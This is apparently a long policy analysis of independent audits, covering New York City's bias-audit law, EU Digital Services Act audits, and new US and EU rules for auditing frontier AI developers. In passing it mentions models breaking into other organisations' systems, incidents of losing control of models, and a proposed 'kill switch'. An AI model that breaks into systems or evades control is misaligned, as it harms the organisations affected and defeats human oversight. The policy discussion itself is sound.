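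The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. It received two complaints, and only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls to the city's helpline went to the right place, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers complied. Applicants often don't know that software has screened them, as the Comptroller's office noted in a statement reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

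The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some concerning the auditor's independence or the data and methods. If all 17 were real, the department had caught about 6% of them. All 32 companies had published audits, so even a perfect review of them could not have found an employer that kept its audit or its software secret.

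Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. An employer that saw a 1% chance of paying it would face an expected cost of about $5,500, far less than a discrimination lawsuit could cost.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, review audits more carefully and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

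AI Audits USA reports that the department has committed to "more proactive enforcement", which seems inconsistent with those refusals. Timko and Schmidt give a more detailed account, though their firm sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. DLA Piper suggested in January 2026 that employers might face tougher enforcement, and in April RiskTemplate still described it as yet to come. The promised changes would not affect what the audit measures, and the employer would still be the first to decide whether the law applies.

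### What the EU requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. They must give auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) notes that this includes data about algorithms. The law entitles auditors to more access than most AI evaluators have obtained by agreement.

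The law also has rules on independence, although the company still chooses its auditor. The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous year, its fee can't depend on the result, and the company must change auditors after ten years.

Further rules from the European Commission, known as the delegated regulation, require auditors to reach their conclusions with reasonable assurance, as in a full financial audit. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Auditors who can't reach an opinion must explain why. If an opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or justify its refusal.

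### What the auditors concluded

Of the 19 first-round audit reports under the Digital Services Act, only Wikipedia's contained no negative conclusion (Gjorgjiev, 2026). In the second round, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion (KPMG, *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, 2026). A single failed duty can make the overall opinion negative. Where auditors reached a conclusion on an individual duty, 79% of their opinions were positive and 6% were negative, down from 11% negative in the first round. KPMG, which carries out some of these audits, describes this as steady improvement. Better compliance could explain the change, but so could more lenient auditors or a different mix of companies.

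Auditors were much less sure about the broadest duties. The table gives their second-round opinions on the duties on systemic risks (large-scale harms to users or society) and the protection of minors.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Assess how the service's design affects those risks | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
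| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

On the much simpler duty of keeping the documents behind a risk assessment, 87% of opinions were positive.

Auditors did report failures when the duty was specific. For example, services must promptly tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge the decision. An auditor can test compliance by comparing a sample of reports with the replies. The share of negative opinions on this duty rose from 15% in the first round to 43% in the second.

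*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the early third-round reports on 1 December 2026, when some were still missing. FTI Consulting had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument, but its negative opinion did not change the company's policy.

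### Elections and the duties that auditors skipped

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services to assess systemic risks, including risks to elections. In the first round of audits, auditors declined to conclude on the main risk duties for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok because the European Commission was investigating those companies (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). For Facebook, the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions, although it said the company had cooperated fully.

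The audit firms' industry group argues that the Commission may have important evidence the auditors haven't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel replies that the law contains no exemption for duties under investigation, and that an audit matters most where regulators suspect a problem. FTI did reach conclusions on X's risk duties during an investigation, which suggests the others could have done so. An auditor can judge the evidence it has and warn readers that the Commission may have more. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice of withholding conclusions on duties under investigation.

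KPMG's first audit of TikTok, dated September 2024, therefore contained no conclusion on how the company handled election risks. Two months later, Romania held the first round of a presidential election. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that TikTok's recommendations, helped by networks of fake accounts, appear to have boosted a once-marginal candidate. The audit covered the period up to June 2024, so it could not have examined that campaign, but a conclusion on election risks might have exposed weak preparations.

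### When the company defines its own duties

The Digital Services Act does not precisely define many of its terms. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law, and EY's report made Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. For example, services must suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook's lowest threshold was seven violations in a year, which led to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook followed this rule, but Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. An AI developer audited only against its own safety framework would also have the advantage of defining the terms it is audited against.

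Solarova and colleagues compared the first-round audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule forbids advertising based on profiling when a service knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors accepted users' stated ages as the test, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had checked how the service sorted minors from adults "with reasonable accuracy" but published no accuracy figure. Both companies received positive conclusions.

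TikTok's auditors admitted that they did not have enough evidence about changes to its recommendation system, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. Four reports are too few to establish a pattern. But if disclosing limitations leads to more negative conclusions, companies have a reason to prefer auditors who disclose less.

The auditors also did little testing of their own, according to Holznagel. EY reported inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of complaints about illegal content. Auditors of computer systems often test an automated process only once, because unchanged software should do the same thing each time. A single test is reasonable for a confirmation message but not for a recommendation system that keeps learning from new data. EY's report on YouTube gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, partly because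 algorithms may not work consistently. Holznagel considers this possible inconsistency a reason to test them.

Auditors also cannot rely on a platform's own explanations of why it shows users particular videos. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34% of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos". The researchers propose that auditors create test accounts that behave like real users, for example teenagers and adults, and compare what the platform shows each account.

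The Commission has since clarified some duties. In July 2025 it published guidelines on protecting minors, which give auditors a standard that the companies did not write. Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines.

### How X replaced a critical auditor

In the first round, FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on a service's main risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X refused to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

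X then hired a different firm, BDO, which followed the industry group's guidance and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Its opinions on the other duties were all positive or positive with comments, but its overall opinion was negative because of the Commission's investigations. X's published record on individual duties therefore improved, without any evidence that its risk assessments had improved.

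Albert suspects that X wanted a more lenient auditor, which is plausible, but X could have had other reasons. FTI's report was also imperfect. KPMG could not tell which professional standard FTI had used to claim reasonable assurance, whereas 17 of the 19 first-round audits used the same international standard.

### Which design choices made audits a formality

| | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
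| **Who decides whether a company needs an audit** | The employer, in practice | The Commission, based on user numbers |
| **What the auditor checks** | Fixed ratios for sex, race and ethnicity | Broad duties, often as the company defines them |
| **What counts as failing** | Nothing | Breaking a duty, often with no agreed threshold |
| **Who chooses and pays the auditor** | The employer | The platform |
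| **Who enforces the law** | A city department, mainly after complaints | The Commission, mainly through its own investigations |

Neither law had a comparison group like the one in the Gujarat experiment, so nobody can measure how much each choice weakened the audits. The clearest evidence is about coverage. The Commission names the services that need an audit, so KPMG could report that Temu and XNXX had not published theirs by December 2025, whereas nobody could compile a list of missing audits for New York.

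New York specified the exact calculation, and EU lawmakers left many criteria open, but neither approach produced much information about actual harm. Auditors can miss a problem even with a precise measure, and they can avoid judging it if the duty is vague. The EU auditors' findings on replies to complaints suggest that precise criteria work well when they match the harm, but this inference rests on one duty.

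The evidence that payment distorted these audits is weaker. X dropped a critical auditor, but FTI gave Pornhub a second negative rating, which suggests that auditors do not always lose a client after a harsh opinion. The Gujarat experiment is much better evidence that payment distorts audits.

In New York, weak enforcement is well documented, but its effect on compliance is unknown. The Commission has been tougher. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for an inadequate risk assessment, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026), and has fined AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe products. It has also preliminarily found that Meta underestimated the risk of scam advertisements, a finding Meta rejects. The Commission based this finding partly on Meta's answers to its questions and on complaints from national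 authorities, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. It may also have used the audits, but the auditors had declined to give an overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram in the second round.

An AI company will soon come under the same system. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI must assess ChatGPT's risks, including those to elections, from January 2027 (National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026)). On 4 December the Commission also began evaluating the whole law, and it aims to finish by November 2027 (The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026)). ChatGPT's first audit may therefore begin before the Commission has decided whether auditors can skip the duties it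 is investigating.

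## What current rules and standards require of AI safety audits

Illinois will be the first US state to require yearly independent audits of how frontier AI developers manage catastrophic risk, starting in 2028. California passed two laws on AI audits in September 2026, but they regulate auditors and don't require developers to hire one. In Europe, a voluntary code calls for developers to bring in outside testers, and the European Commission can conduct its own examination of a model.

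| Instrument | Who must be audited | Who picks the auditor | Access guaranteed | What the public gets | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California SB 53; New York RAISE Act** | Nobody | Not applicable | None for auditors | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules |
| **California AB 1405** | Nobody | The company | None, but the auditor must report gaps | Nothing; the report goes to the company | The auditor can lose its registration |
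| **California SB 813** | Nobody | The company | None | No audit results | The verifier can lose its designation |
| **Illinois AI Safety Measures Act** | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | The developer | All "reasonably necessary" materials | A summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **EU Code of Practice (voluntary)** | Signatories' most powerful models, with exceptions | The developer | Enough to evaluate the model | Summaries, where necessary | The Commission can act under the AI Act |
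| **EU AI Act** | Models the Commission decides to evaluate | The Commission | The model, including source code | No duty to publish the evaluation | Market restrictions; fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **White House accord (voluntary)** | Six signatories | Each company | Nothing binding | Nothing binding | No legal penalty |

### California's disclosure law

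SB 53's main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

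Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state of California, but the law sets a high threshold for what counts as one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The governor has since asked for a wider definition that would cover the recent cases of models breaking into other organisations' systems. The Legislature also exempted incident reports from the state's public records law, so an auditor can't request them to check a company's own incident log.

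Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later laws. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks the rules, but someone has to discover the violation first. The law gives outside auditors no right to see the evidence behind a published claim.

### California's rules for auditors

AB 1405 regulates who may audit. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might not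 count, so people could do some of the most important safety work without registering.

To register, an auditor submits its qualifications, the standards it uses, and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Requiring a basis for accuracy claims could be valuable, because an auditor that advertises a high detection rate would have to explain where the figure comes from. But the law doesn't require the state to test an auditor's competence before listing it, and the registry must carry a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

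The independence rules bar auditors from examining systems they helped to design, or companies in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. A normal fee does not count as such an interest. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Individual auditors can't seek a job with the company during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier draft of the rules would have made them wait a year. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

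The auditor's report must cover the audit's scope and results, suggested fixes, and whether the company followed its own safety standards. It must also disclose what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access, which many voluntary reports leave out. But the auditor gives this report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. A company could keep an unfavourable report private, as some New York employers reportedly did with their bias audits.

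Auditors must keep their reports and the supporting documents for at least ten years. If a model caused a disaster in 2033, investigators could use the files from a 2030 audit to check whether the auditor had missed or omitted a warning. This makes careless work riskier for auditors, provided that someone with the legal power to see the files asks for them.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier above registration. The state will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations after considering their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. These verifiers may charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the results. According to GovBuddy's text of *SB 813* (2026), the law doesn't require developers to hire a verifier or undergo a covered audit to operate in the state.

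An earlier draft of the law would have created a state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Under the final law, verifiers propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply. The rigor of the audits therefore depends largely on how critically state officials review those proposals.

SB 813 also gives developers a possible legal reason to choose an audit. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court could take the audit as a sign of care, but the developer could still lose. A law-firm summary on Mondaq suggests that an audit may reduce liability. But an audit could also increase liability. For example, if the auditor had warned about a weak filter and the developer ignored the warning, the claimant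 could use the report to show that the developer knew about the problem.

Courts will have to decide how much weight to give a three-week AAL-1 audit compared with a year of close monitoring. Even so, this rule is better than automatically protecting any developer that has been audited, which would have encouraged companies to buy the cheapest audit.

California does require independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots under SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed the day after the other two laws. According to a summary on Mondaq, children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or their parents, can sue. This gives people outside government a reason to look for violations, which New York City's bias-audit law largely failed to do. But a child-safety audit would not check whether the same model could help with a cyberattack.

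### The governor's order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, California Governor Newsom told officials to carry out both audit laws sooner. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets deadlines of 1 May 2027 for the criteria for verification organisations and 1 December 2027 for the registry. The first Mondaq summary gives both dates for the registry, but the order gives only the December date. The order does not move the 2029 ban on unregistered audits, so for about 13 months auditors will be able to register but won't have to.

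The order also asked for advice by 16 November on four possible changes:

- placing verifiers inside large developers' offices to carry out regular audits;
- requiring independent checks of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with a verifier repeatedly testing that it works;
- making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

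The resulting recommendations go much further than the September laws. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

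The recommendations also ask the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. METR's Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). State assignment, which was part of the Gujarat reform, would reduce that pressure.

One proposal, a state surcharge on audit fees to help fund a public computing service, could work against the others. A 10% surcharge would add $100,000 to a $1 million audit but only $30,000 to a $300,000 one, giving companies another reason to choose the smaller audit. A flat levy on developers would avoid this.

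None of these recommendations is binding. California's legislators can propose new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### What Illinois will require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year starting in 2028. Its revenue and computing thresholds match California's. The auditor must judge whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that covers safety frameworks and public statements about risk, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

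The developer writes the framework, so it could pass much of the audit by promising little. But the same section of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who takes the text literally would therefore have to examine what the developer has claimed about its models, as well as whether staff followed the framework. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a developer that sincerely but wrongly claimed its model could not help a novice make a weapon might have broken no rule.

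The text of the Illinois Act gives the audit a narrower scope than *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper describes the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the duty to report incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor may not have to check whether the developer reported every incident.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an auditing firm that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes a consulting firm that earns money by helping customers use the developer's models, as Accenture does with Claude.

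The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The law does not mention running the model or interviewing staff, so an auditor who needed to do either would have to argue that this right covers it. Developers can make auditors read documents on site and stop them from taking notes or making copies. This protects secrets but could make it hard for a second auditor to check the audit.

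The auditor must name the people involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the methods and information used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, which it redacts itself. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials also receive the redacted copy, which makes it harder for them to tell whether the developer hid something important. The California recommendations would avoid this problem.

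A developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes a banned false statement faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. An AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so risking the first fine could cost a developer less than the audit. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and bad publicity may matter more than the fine.

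The law also protects certain safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal officials, or to particular people inside the company. It does not cover reports to the outside auditor, so an employee who told the auditor about a missing safety test would be protected only if another law applied. This gap is serious given that OpenAI dismissed researchers who had spoken to evaluators.

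The law requires developers to hire an auditor each year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit. By the time the first reports appear, new models will probably have replaced today's frontier models.

### Does New York require an audit?

WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported that New York's RAISE Act requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. Legal summaries contradict this. Levi and colleagues call Illinois unique in requiring an audit, DLA Piper (2026) describes the Illinois law as the only US AI law that requires one, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the audit among the features Illinois added to what New York and California already had. The lawyers are more likely to be right, since they were comparing the laws for clients who must comply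 with them. New York's amended law therefore appears to require disclosure and incident reports, much like SB 53, but no independent check of what developers disclose.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. Providers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to help show that they comply. Signatories to its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models, in addition to running their own tests.

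The Code allows two exceptions to outside evaluation. The first applies if a developer's model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The developer makes this comparison itself, so it can skip outside evaluation based on a judgement that outsiders might have disputed. The second applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable because there are so few evaluators, but a developer might also fail to find any because it offered poor access or too little time.

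Even when no exception applies, the Code requires less than a full audit. Outside evaluators test the model, but they do not have to check whether the company's records are complete or whether staff followed its procedures.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model and its source code. It can also restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market. For a developer with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be 3% of that revenue, or $900 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

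These powers address the main weakness of voluntary audits, which is that a developer can refuse access. But they are for investigating particular concerns, such as gaps in a company's documents or signs of a systemic risk, and nothing requires the Commission to examine every frontier model each year.

### Proposals and promises in Washington

Congress has not yet required audits of frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which is still a bill, would license competing verifiers. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire federally licensed verifiers. If Congress passed such a law, Illinois could let developers follow it instead of the state's rules, provided the audits it required were at least roughly as strict.

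The companies that signed the voluntary White House accord promised to hire auditors by 31 December but have not yet settled what those auditors must test. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on the last day for a narrow audit of a claim it already knows to be true. The accord may still be useful if it leads companies to grant access sooner than the law requires, but outsiders will need to see the contracts to judge whether it does.

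### Why a certificate does not verify a safety claim

The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but each existing standard for frontier AI covers only part of the work. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and openness. The July 2026 guidance from the international network of government institutes covers how to design, run and report tests. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance gives the industry's view of how to work with outside assessors.

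An auditor could combine these, for instance by using AEF-1 to negotiate the terms and the network's advice to plan the tests. But none of them sets the level of risk at which a model is too dangerous to release.

Companies can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard requires an organisation to write an AI policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, carry out internal audits and correct problems. An outside certifier checks that these processes exist and work as described. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what they must know about AI.

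Under ISO/IEC 42001, each organisation sets its own risk criteria. One developer might refuse to release a model that raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous task by 10 percentage points or more, while another might set the limit at 40. Both could earn the certificate if they assessed the risk regularly, recorded the results and followed their own rules. A better-trained certifier would check those processes more reliably, but would still not have to judge whether either limit was safe or repeat the developer's tests.

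The organisation also chooses which activities the certificate covers. A developer could certify its service for business customers and leave out its internal research models, and a buyer who saw only the certification logo might not notice the omission.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had earned an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Its contractors later used models with the bioweapon filters off for eleven months before it disclosed the problem. The standard does not require comparing the requests served with the requests filtered, which could have exposed the gap, so the problem doesn't show that the certifier made a mistake.

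Certification can still help a safety auditor, because a company with an orderly system is more likely to have lists of its models, records of exceptions and the names of the people who approved them.

### Is the field too immature for mandates?

Industry groups argue that governments are moving too soon. TechNet, a group of technology executives, warned during the debate over the Illinois bill that private companies would have to make highly subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards, according to PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits*. At a committee hearing covered by Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature" and said that a registry without clear standards would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust".

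The software industry group BSA also objected to SB 813, warning that the state could favour particular tests and methods before the field had matured. It argued that policymakers should first decide where independent verification is necessary.

Supporters reply that developers should not be the only judges of their own work. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the public can't expect the industry "to simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told the committee that businesses could not function without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could build similar confidence in AI. Not all developers think audits are premature, since OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the Illinois bill.

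Accountants auditing financial statements can check a bank balance with the bank, but nobody has an equally reliable way to confirm that a model lacks a dangerous ability. In *AuditBench*, an AI investigator often missed flaws that researchers had planted. The industry's objection is therefore strong for claims about what a model can do. If the law required a firm verdict on such claims, auditors might give false reassurance or fail developers because of poor tests.

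The objection is much weaker for claims about what a company did, because auditors can check those against records without a mature science of AI. Lawmakers could require audits of such claims now. For claims about dangerous abilities, they could require outside testing and let the auditor report that the evidence was inconclusive.

Besides risking an accident, waiting slows the development of auditing. Auditors improve their methods by doing audits, and few organisations will train large teams without reliable demand for their work. BSA's worry about locking in poor methods is a good reason to make standards easy to change, and SB 813 requires the state to review its criteria regularly. In Illinois, the delay until 2028 gives auditors and officials about a year to agree on better criteria. If they don't, auditors will have to judge developers largely against frameworks that the developers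 wrote themselves.
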